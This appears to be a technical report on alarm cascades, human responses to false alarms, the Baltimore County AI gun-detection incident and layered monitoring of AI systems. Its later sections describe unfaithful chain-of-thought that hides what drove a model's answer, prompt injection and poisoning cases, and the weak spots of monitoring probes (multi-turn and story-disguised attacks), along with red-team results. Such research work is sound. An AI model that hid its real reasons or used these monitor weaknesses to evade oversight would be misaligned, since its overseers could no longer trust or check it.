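A faithful explanation reports what drove the score, even if the score is wrong. Testing for faithfulness therefore improves precision only if explanations of false alarms fail the test more often than explanations of real faults. If 90 percent of both pass, the test lowers false alarms from 100 a day to 90 and recall from 0.95 to 0.855, and precision stays at 0.9 percent.

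*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared explanations of right and wrong answers from models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Explanations produced by a separate program were about equally faithful for both. Claude 4.6's explanations of its own answers were much more faithful when the answers were right, but for ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 the difference was hardly noticeable. Adding worked examples to the prompt removed most of Claude's difference. Requiring explanations to pass a faithfulness test might therefore help with one model and prompt but not with another.

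*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of access to patient records, describes a false alarm that had a readable explanation. A doctor on call had opened a record at eight in the evening, shortly after the patient's discharge. SHAP attributed the score to the time since discharge and the length of the session. Restoring both to normal would presumably lower the score, so the explanation would pass that test. But the access was legitimate because the doctor was on call, and checking that would require the rota.

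An attribution can also hide the mistake. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examined models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. One prediction broke a physical rule because of the way the model used groundwater depth. SHAP ranked groundwater depth last of the four inputs because it had little effect on the output, so an engineer who checked only the top-ranked inputs would have missed the problem.

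### When a language model's reasons did not drive its verdict

A language model can write a plausible justification for a verdict it reached for other reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the output. They argue that a model's written reasoning often fails this standard and needs separate verification.

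To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers commonly ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning includes the hint. In a 2025 test that Barez and colleagues cite, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25 percent of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent.

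*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers, so a gate that checks only the final answer could easily miss the hint's influence. The figures also depend on the classification method. Three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

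In a control room, the hint could be an old note in the maintenance log that a pump's alarms are harmless. The model might dismiss a candidate because of that note but cite pressure readings as its reason. The explanation would pass the lookup test because the readings exist. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a more demanding test, altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way.

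Other results are more favourable. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations from 18 models and found that they helped other models predict the behaviour of the models that gave them.

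### What a checkable claim can expose

Defenders of explanation gates reply that a checkable claim helps people find errors they would miss with only a score, even if the model did not base its verdict on that claim. An engineer can't test anything specific from an anomaly score of 0.9, but can use a flow balance to refute the claim that a tank is leaking. CloudAnoAgent's verifier likewise checks only whether the data fit the named fault, without considering the model's reasons. The four-point fall in false alarms is direct evidence that such checks can help.

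Barez and colleagues also support using written reasoning for communication and monitoring. They describe a model that calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. A reader can spot that inconsistency without access to the model's internals.

A true claim can still be irrelevant, and a model that chooses its own claims can leave out the evidence against them. The designer can prevent this by fixing the checks in advance, so that every candidate alarm from a water tank, for example, needs a flow balance, a search of the maintenance log and a comparison with the valve positions. These checks don't need an explanation, so running them first as an ordinary filter would show whether requiring an explanation removes any further false alarms.

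## How operators judge alarms and explanations, and who may act

Like detectors, operators miss some real faults and act on some false alarms, for example by stopping a pump or calling the police. The cascade formulas therefore apply to them as to any other stage. But operators learn from the alarms they receive, so changing the detector's threshold may also change their error rates.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

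Psychologists distinguish two ways of responding to an alarm system. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert tells the user to, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. For example, an operator who investigates every alarm is fully compliant, and one who never looks at the tank level while the alarm is silent is fully reliant.

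In theory, operators' compliance with alarms should depend only on precision, and their reliance on silence only on how often silence is correct. With the unverified detector in the worked example, about 99 percent of alarms are false, but silence is wrong in only about one window in 200,000. A rational operator would therefore doubt the alarms but not check the gauges between them.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students pressed a key whenever the gauge left its permitted range. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure.

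One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60 percent of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. The sensitivity score in the next table measures how well the students distinguished failures from normal trials.

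| Alarm | Sensitivity (higher is better) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

The alarm with many false alarms was worse than no alarm on both measures. The alarm with many misses did not differ significantly from no alarm.

Students with the false-alarm-prone system agreed with 93 percent of its true alarms and 35 percent of its false ones. Dixon and colleagues infer from these students' slow responses that they checked the gauge before agreeing. Students with the miss-prone system caught 95 percent of the failures it missed, because they kept watching the gauge. When its alarm sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm, so the misses did not reduce their compliance.

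False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Silence was always correct for the group with many false alarms, so these students had no reason to watch the gauge between alarms. Yet even in trials without an alarm, they controlled the joystick significantly worse than the perfect-alarm group. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the frequent sounds may have interrupted the students, or that the students may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm. They also suggest that false alarms could damage trust in the whole system more than misses do, because people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss.

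Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared similar alarms in simulated drone flights and tracked where the pilots looked (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). They report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

Research on drivers is less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same when the false-alarm rate changed. In one, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

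### What this means for the earlier stages

In the worked example, about 10 false alarms and 0.855 real faults a day reach the operator after one verifier. An operator with the same error rates as the students who had many false alarms would intervene unnecessarily 3.5 times a day and handle 0.80 faults a day correctly. These figures are only illustrative, because half of the students' trials contained failures and 56 percent of that group's alarms were real. In a control room where one alarm in 13 is real, operators would probably dismiss more alarms, both real and false.

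The earlier break-even test counted the time that false alarms take up but not their effect on how operators respond to the alarms they examine. The verifier in the example discards a tenth of the detected faults, but operators still handle more faults if receiving fewer alarms makes them at least 11 percent more likely to act on a real one, for example by raising that probability from 0.80 to 0.89.

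However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews evidence that people monitor an automated aid less carefully when it is highly reliable, particularly if it doesn't explain its behaviour. If nine alarms in ten are real, an operator may stop checking for the false one. The review also cites a study in which people found more of the aid's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than when they worked without it.

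*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that in many experiments, people working with an alarm system distinguished real events from false ones less well than the system did alone, because they followed its advice too rarely. People should overrule the system only if they can tell real events from false ones better than it can. An operator who knows that a pump is under repair can do this, but one who sees only the detector's chart may not be able to.

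### Giving operators a way to check

*Decision-Making and Response Strategies in Interaction with Alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants in total. When participants had no way to check an alarm and no more than half of the alarms were real, most of them ignored a significant number of alarms. Letting them check whether an alarm was valid greatly reduced this behavior, even when checking took more effort. But the benefit depended on how much other work they had. A control room therefore gains more from a quick way to check an alarm, such as a link to the maintenance log, if its operators also have time to use it.

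An alarm can also show the operator how likely it is to be real. A likelihood alarm might use amber for a 10 percent chance and red for an 80 percent chance. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared such alarms with ordinary ones while participants also worked on a second task. Participants with likelihood alarms did better at both tasks. When participants could also check the alarms against the underlying data, both groups handled alarms better, but only the group with ordinary alarms did worse at the second task. This suggests that likelihood alarms helped people decide which alarms to check.

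Softening an alarm's wording may achieve little on its own. *The message matters* tested a computer aid for finding cancers in breast scans and varied whether its message described a cancer as "present" or "likely". The wording made no significant difference to how many cancers participants missed. They missed more cancers when the aid advised against recalling the patient, so a verifier that marks a candidate as probably harmless could similarly lead a plant operator to miss more real anomalies. A likelihood alarm is useful only if its levels correspond to different chances of the alarm being real.

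The order in which people receive information also matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared several ways of presenting an aid's marks on a scan. Participants missed 21 percent of cancers when they used the marks to confirm a search they had already made, and 32 percent when they could call up the marks during the search. False alarms did not increase. If there is time, a control room could similarly ask operators to look at the readings before showing them the detector's suspected cause.

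### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation helps only if it makes operators more likely to accept real alarms or reject false ones. Experiments on people doing their own jobs are better evidence of this than the seven practitioners' ratings of hypothetical sensor rankings, because those practitioners made no decisions about alarms.

*Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable result. In one experiment, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. In another, radiologists made 5,650 judgements about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. Everyone received a model's prediction, and half also received a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. With the heatmap, performance was 7.7 percentage points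 higher among the factory workers (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 points higher among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3), so the benefit could be small or substantial.

Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, studied professional fraud analysts reviewing real transactions. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with a model's score as well, and finally with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a similar program. They were more accurate with an explanation than with just the data and score, but they were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. The explanations may therefore have recovered only part of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score.

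In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated this work with a design closer to the analysts' job. They found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to seemingly minor choices in experimental design.

The fraud and factory experiments used different kinds of explanation. A heatmap shows a factory worker where to look on the product, and the worker can see at once whether that spot is scratched. A fraud analyst who learns that the time of purchase raised the score still has to decide whether that time is suspicious. A ranking of sensors in a water plant is more like the fraud explanation, unless the operator can quickly check the top-ranked sensor against a gauge. The ranking may also be wrong, as it often was in the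 test by Fung and colleagues. No experiment described here measured whether such rankings help plant operators.

The comparison group also matters. The factory and hospital experiments compared a prediction with and without a heatmap, so they measure how much the heatmap helps people who already have a prediction. The fraud study also included people working without the model. Had it left them out, its explanations would have looked like an unqualified success.

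Explanations can also make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at judging it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how openly an automated aid should show its workings, participants followed the aid's advice in 68 percent of the trials in which it made an error and in 74.6 percent of a set of eight trials without such errors. These figures combine all participants, so they do not isolate the effect of transparency, but they do show that a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of good judgement. Trust ratings are not much better evidence, since trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often people complied.

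An experiment on alarms should therefore report real and false alarms separately, because results for real alarms alone would not show any increase in unnecessary interventions. Suppose an explanation raises the share of real alarms that operators accept from 80 to 90 percent and the share of false alarms they accept from 30 to 40 percent. With the 10 false alarms and 0.855 faults that remain each day after one verifier, operators would handle 0.09 more faults and make one more unnecessary intervention a day. The explanation is worthwhile if a missed fault does more harm than about 12 unnecessary interventions.

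### Using explanations to correct the detector

An operator can also use an explanation to correct the detector, which affects later alarms as well. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a loom that weaves labels and decorative fabrics. Four detectors scored the loom's electrical readings, and a program combined the scores and expressed the result as readable rules.

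Experts reviewed these rules after each of the loom's three anomalous episodes. After the first, they kept and refined a rule for a high current with a sharp drop in voltage. After the second, they added a rule for a high current with distorted waveforms but no such drop. The two rules also covered the third episode. The experts removed rules that only described known operating conditions or production changes.

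The automatic parts of the system ranked anomalous readings above normal ones 99.46 percent of the time, compared with 97.71 percent for the best single detector. Risca and colleagues do not report this figure for the version the experts edited, and they did not measure the accuracy of the experts' decisions. The evidence comes from one loom and three episodes, so it shows that such editing is possible but not how often it would help.

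Editing rules can also cause missed faults. An expert who deletes a rule because it fires during idle periods may remove the only rule that would catch a fault during those periods. To check for this, engineers can replay known faults through the edited rules before using them, as they would after changing a filter.

### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

Operators may correctly reject a false alarm and still not stop the response to it. On October 20, 2025, a camera system in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun. School staff recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert, but armed police came anyway.

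The system, Omnilert, scans images from thousands of school cameras for guns. An Omnilert spokesperson said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had verified it and forwarded it to the district within seconds. So the first human check did not filter out the false alarm.

The district's safety staff then made the second check. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that these staff validate or cancel each alert, and that only a validated one should lead to a call to the police. Other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information. The update gives this timeline:

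| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The review took at most about two minutes and reached the right answer. But the principal already had the original alert and could still use it to start a police response.

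Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the following month. According to The Banner's *IG says no bias found*, the inspector general found that the system had shown no bias and had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand rather than to the bag. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that enlarging the image on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

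Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The investigators could not confirm that administrators had attended the original training, because the district supplied no attendance records.

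Four students filed a lawsuit in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, their complaint says the alert carried a 90 percent confidence rating and the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of it. The complaint also says police, many with guns drawn, ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. No court has ruled on these claims. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the students are asking the court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

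The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* states that the inspector general found 99 percent of the system's alerts to be false positives. The Banner reports a narrower finding, that fewer than 1 percent of alerts required staff to notify the police. The two findings are not equivalent, because an alert about a security guard's real gun would be correct but would not require a call to the police. On either account, the confidence rating in the complaint would be a poor guide to how likely an alert was to signal a real threat.

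Human reviewers can also fail to catch a false alarm. At a Florida middle school that used a different system, ZeroEyes, a student's clarinet set off a lockdown. ZeroEyes has its own analysts confirm each alert before it notifies a school or the police, and Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, concludes that this check apparently failed. Better reviewers might have prevented this lockdown, whereas the reviewers in Baltimore County had already made the right decision.

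### Who may turn an alarm into action

The district designed its checks as a cascade, in which police would come only if the safety staff validated the alert. In practice, anyone who had received the original message could bypass the staff and contact the police directly, so each extra recipient added another way around the check.

A small chance of error per person therefore adds up. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on a cancelled alert, about one cancelled alert in 670 would lead to a response. A district with 2,000 cancelled alerts could expect three such responses, even if its reviewers made no mistakes.

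TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports Omnilert's view that an alert needs to stay cancelled once someone has cancelled it. A designer can build this rule into the software by linking every message to a single record of the alarm, so that anyone who opens an old message sees the word "cancelled" over the image. The dispatcher can also check that record before sending anyone. A screenshot has no such link, so the dispatcher would need to ask for the alarm's number and look up its status. People who receive alerts only for information could receive them after the review.

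A plant needs the same arrangement. If an engineer has shown that a tank alarm came from a faulty sensor, a colleague on the next shift should not be able to shut down the process because of the original alarm. But anyone with new evidence, such as water on the floor, must be able to raise a new alarm, because otherwise one mistaken cancellation would prevent everyone from doing so.

The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a result in one special case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a person in a crowd by their face. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The EU has postponed its start date from August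 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The rule would not cover a gun detector that recognises objects, or an anomaly detector in a water plant. A detector that serves as a safety component of a water supply could still fall under the Act's general human oversight requirements, which do not call for a second person.

When two people must confirm an alarm, fewer false alarms get through. If each person accepts 93 percent of true alarms and 35 percent of false ones, as the students did, and their errors are independent, both accept 86 percent of the true alarms and 12 percent of the false ones. If their verdicts on false alarms have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 19 percent of the false ones. The word "separately" in the Act matters because a second person who has heard the first one's opinion is more likely to repeat a mistake. The second check also rejects some true alarms, so it suits actions that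 do serious harm when the alarm is false.

### The time each check uses

A check is useful only if it finishes while someone can still prevent the harm. The designer can work backwards from the moment of damage:

time for the operator = time before harm − detection − automatic checks − time to carry out the action

Suppose the tank's inlet valve in the flow-balance example sticks open, and the water rises 0.5 mm a second. If the water starts 300 mm below the rim, it overflows after 600 seconds. The next table uses the longest delay possible under the three-out-of-five persistence rule, and invented times for the verifier and for closing a backup valve.

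| Step | Time needed | Time left before overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the first ten-second window | 10 seconds | 590 seconds |
| Persistence rule passes the candidate | 40 seconds | 550 seconds |
| Verifier examines it | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |
| Backup valve closes | 20 seconds | 500 seconds |

The operator has 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes, to notice the alarm, examine it and give the order. That is slightly less than the ten minutes per alarm on which the industry's targets are based. An operator who is free could probably do this in time, but one who has just started on another alarm might not.

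Removing the verifier would save only 30 seconds here, much less than the operator's delay. If the inflow were ten times as fast, the tank would overflow after 60 seconds, but the automatic steps alone would take 100 seconds. For such a fault, the designer has to let the system act on the first flag and check it afterwards, or use a simple level switch that closes the valve without waiting for the detector.

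A check that does not affect the immediate response can run while the operator works, as with the delayed sensor ranking described earlier. In Baltimore County, the district's staff took up to two minutes to check an alert. People could die during a delay of that length if a gun were real, but if police had responded to every alert, more than 99 percent of those armed responses would have been needless.

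### When nobody answers

If the deadline passes without an answer, the system has to do something, and doing nothing is one of the choices. Let p be the probability that an unanswered alarm is real, H the harm that a timely action would prevent, and A the harm the action does if nothing is wrong. Acting automatically pays if

p × H > (1 − p) × A

With the unverified detector in the worked example, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if the fault would do more than about 105 times as much harm as an unnecessary action. This threshold falls to about 12 after one verifier and about 1.3 after two, so a plant with better verification can automate more of its responses. The calculation assumes that unanswered alarms are as likely to be real as the others, which may be wrong if operators leave the least convincing ones until last.

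The harm of an unnecessary action depends largely on whether someone can undo it. Closing the inlet valve for ten minutes reduces production slightly, and the operator can reopen it. Releasing a chemical into drinking water is much harder to reverse. A lockdown can end within minutes, but the fear it causes may last longer. The Banner reported that the student in Baltimore County was in therapy a month after the police response.

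Even a reversible action becomes disruptive if the system repeats it often. If all ten false alarms a day in the worked example went unanswered and each closed the valve for ten minutes, the tank would be without its supply for 100 minutes a day. The designer also has to consider what else the action affects, since closing a valve can make a pump run dry. An attacker who knows about the automatic response could also falsify a reading to trigger it.

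A reasonable rule for the tank would be to alert the operator at once, call a second person after three minutes and close the backup valve after seven. The system would check the alarm's status just before closing the valve, and leave the valve open if the alarm had been cancelled. After closing the valve, it would tell the operator what it had done and how to reverse it. It would still need a person's order to drain the tank or add a chemical.

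In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published nonbinding joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies ask plant owners to keep people responsible for safety decisions, train staff to question an AI system's output, and preserve the skills needed to run the plant without it. They also ask for failsafes so that the plant can keep operating safely if the AI system fails, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

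A plant that follows this advice can still close a valve automatically by using a fixed limit and a timer instead of a language model. Engineers can test that rule in advance by checking that the valve closes in time when a simulated alarm goes unanswered and stays open when one is cancelled.

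## Layered monitoring of AI systems

Developers use the same kind of cascade to monitor language models and AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search. A check that needs little computation runs on everything, a stronger model examines whatever the check flags, and people review the few cases that remain. Some systems automatically refuse suspicious requests, so a false alarm inconveniences a user instead of taking up an operator's time.

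### What counts as a fault

The developer has to decide what to look for, such as a request for help with a weapon, a conversation in which bad advice could do serious harm, or an agent that invents facts or obeys an attacker's hidden instructions. The boundary between harmful and harmless cases is often unclear. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble requests from people who defend computers against one.

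Labelled examples are scarce because real cases are rare in ordinary traffic and some failures are hard to provoke on purpose, so researchers often generate examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write training examples and label test conversations. They discarded the conversations that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, which probably made the test conversations easier to classify than real traffic.

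### LumiMAS: checking the logs of groups of agents

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, monitor applications in which several agents work together, such as a trip planner with three agents. Their system has four steps:

1. A logger records when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model and every use of a tool.
2. Neural networks trained on normal runs compress each log and try to reconstruct it. One network uses 35 measurements, such as running time and tool failures, and another uses a numerical representation of the agents' text. A third combines the two. If the reconstruction is poor, the log becomes a candidate.
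3. A classifying agent reads only the flagged logs. It labels each one as benign or as one of five kinds of failure, and the system discards the benign ones.
4. Another agent identifies where the failure began and explains how it spread.

The team simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. Each test used 100 normal logs and 100 with failures, so one percentage point in the next table equals one log. The table shows the combined detector's results on one of the two software platforms, before and after the classifying agent's check.

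| Failure | Recall before | Recall after | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 63% | 58% | 10% | 2% |
| Bias | 69% | 62% | 37% | 31% |
| False information in the request | 90% | 75% | 27% | 7% |
| Request that wastes computation | 100% | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Request with a hidden trigger | 51% | 50% | 27% | 4% |
| Malicious web page | 97% | 85% | 3% | 0% |
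| Poisoned database | 64% | 60% | 64% | 22% |
| Average | 76% | 68% | 28% | 10% |

Solomon and colleagues report that the classifying agent cut the false-alarm rate by about 60 percent on average across their seven applications, with only a slight decrease in recall. "Slight" understates the loss, because in this table the agent discarded about one in nine of the failures the detector had found. On the other platform, average recall fell from 88 to 80 percent and the false-alarm rate from 29 to 6 percent.

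A false-alarm rate of 10 percent is still high if failures are rare. If one run in 100 failed, 10,000 runs would produce about 990 false alarms and 68 real ones, a precision of 6 percent. The classifying agent would already have removed about 1,770 false alarms and nine real ones. That trade is worthwhile if a missed failure does less harm than about 200 false alarms. The team chose the detector's threshold on data in which half the logs contained failures, so the threshold would probably need to be higher where failures are rare, which would lower recall.

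Like other verifiers, the classifying agent seems to be less accurate on the detector's false candidates than on ordinary data. In a separate test, it correctly labelled 95 percent of normal logs as benign. In the table above, it failed to filter out 36 percent of the normal logs that the detector had flagged. The two tests may have used different logs.

The agent was much worse at identifying the type of failure than at recognising normal runs. It often mislabelled attacks as invented facts. An operator who trusted that label might correct the agents' answer without looking for the attacker.

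A language model that checks every log can be a better first stage for some failures. When GPT-4o judged each agent's input and output, it found 93 percent of the bias cases with a false-alarm rate of 11 percent. The combined detector found 65 percent with a false-alarm rate of 33 percent, averaged over five training runs. But in the test with malicious web pages, GPT-4o flagged 87 percent of the normal runs. It took at least five seconds per log, while the combined detector took about a tenth of a second or less.

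Running the classifying agent only on flagged logs saved less time in this test than it would in practice, because half of the logs contained failures. The average decision with the agent took between 6.6 and 12.7 seconds.

Changes to the application can make the detector useless until someone retrains it. When Solomon and colleagues gave the trip planner a new tool for checking the weather, the false-alarm rate rose from 25 to 89 percent. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27 percent. Retraining takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, but it requires new logs of normal runs.

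### How the team graded the explanations

Solomon and colleagues graded the explanations out of ten, with up to four points for identifying the failure's pattern, three for evidence and three for completeness. Automated rules gave an average of 7.5, and three experts who rated a sample gave 7.3.

The averages are similar, but the scores for particular kinds of explanation differ. Under the rules, explanations of attacks in the user's request scored highest, at 8.1, and explanations of bias scored lowest, at 6.9. The experts did the reverse, giving 6.9 to the attack explanations and 7.6 to the bias explanations. At least one of the two methods is therefore a poor measure of how good an explanation is.

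The experts also saw the correct label beside each explanation, so they could judge whether the explanation matched a known failure. An operator has to decide whether there is a failure at all, and the experiment did not test whether the explanations helped with that decision.

### Probes as a first check

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text and estimates from them whether the text has some property, such as being a request for a weapon. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed those numbers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a piece of text about the length of a short word), while a separate small language model would need about 8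 billion.

Probes are less accurate than the best language models. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether a probe could recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, their best probe detected 43 percent of these conversations and the best language model detected 55 percent. They concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where false alarms would affect users, but a probe could work as a first filter.

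One cascade ranks conversations by a probe's score, sends those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averages the two scores. It did better than either method alone for the same amount of computation. Adding a language model that was weaker than the probe still helped, which suggests the two made different mistakes.

The rule for choosing which conversations to send to the language model would need to change in practice. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the doubtful cases were near the middle of the ranking. If only one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, almost all the conversations near the middle would be ordinary, and checking them with the language model would waste computation.

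### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The next table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they instructed to make the same judgement, with the probe they selected for further tests.

| Type of prompt | Error measured | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
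| Legitimate security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long ordinary prompts | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several messages | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests disguised as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Simpler probes did worst on very long prompts. One that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attack requests in them, just as a sum over many sensors can hide a fault in one. Another used only the highest-scoring tokens and caught all of the attack requests, but it also flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average.

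To set the probe's threshold, the team gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as the miss rate. Because ordinary requests are far more common than attacks, a single missed attack can still count as much worse than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count as about 1,000 times as bad.

The team also built a two-threshold cascade, in which a language model judges only the prompts with mid-range probe scores. When the cascade sent about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. The team reports that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy, because most of the error ranges overlap.

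Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The rates in the table come from test sets, so they do not show how often the deployed probes are wrong.

### Anthropic's cascade on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested a cascade that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the internal numbers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

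final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Training the probe was difficult because each label covered a whole exchange, while the probe has to score text as it appears. A harmful exchange can begin with the same harmless question as a benign one, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give that opening a high score. The team therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens, which works somewhat like a persistence rule, and gave more weight in training to the passages that looked most harmful.

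The next table compares the cascade with three earlier systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it obtains sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of input and output | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
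| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The probe cascade uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier that reads the whole exchange. Much of that saving comes from the first stage, where the probe uses almost no compute. In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier used a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, and about 10 percent of traffic went on to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, that cascade's total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, most of it for the first stage. The probe sends on 5.5 percent of traffic, so the total is about 0.055, or one eighth as much, which matches the reduction the team reports.

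The cascade's refusal rate of 0.05 percent is less impressive. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38 percent that an earlier paper reported for the original system, but two systems in their own table refused less. They measured the 0.05 percent in a month-long trial on real traffic starting in December 2025. Out of a million exchanges, the cascade would send 55,000 to the classifier and refuse 500. Some of those 500 may be genuine requests for help with weapons, so the rate is an upper limit on false refusals.

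The evidence on detection comes from people whom Anthropic asked to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, and no attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The same number of attempts would have produced between 1.7 and 3.7 serious weaknesses at the rates found for the earlier systems, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The count also measures the difficulty of finding a successful attack, not recall.

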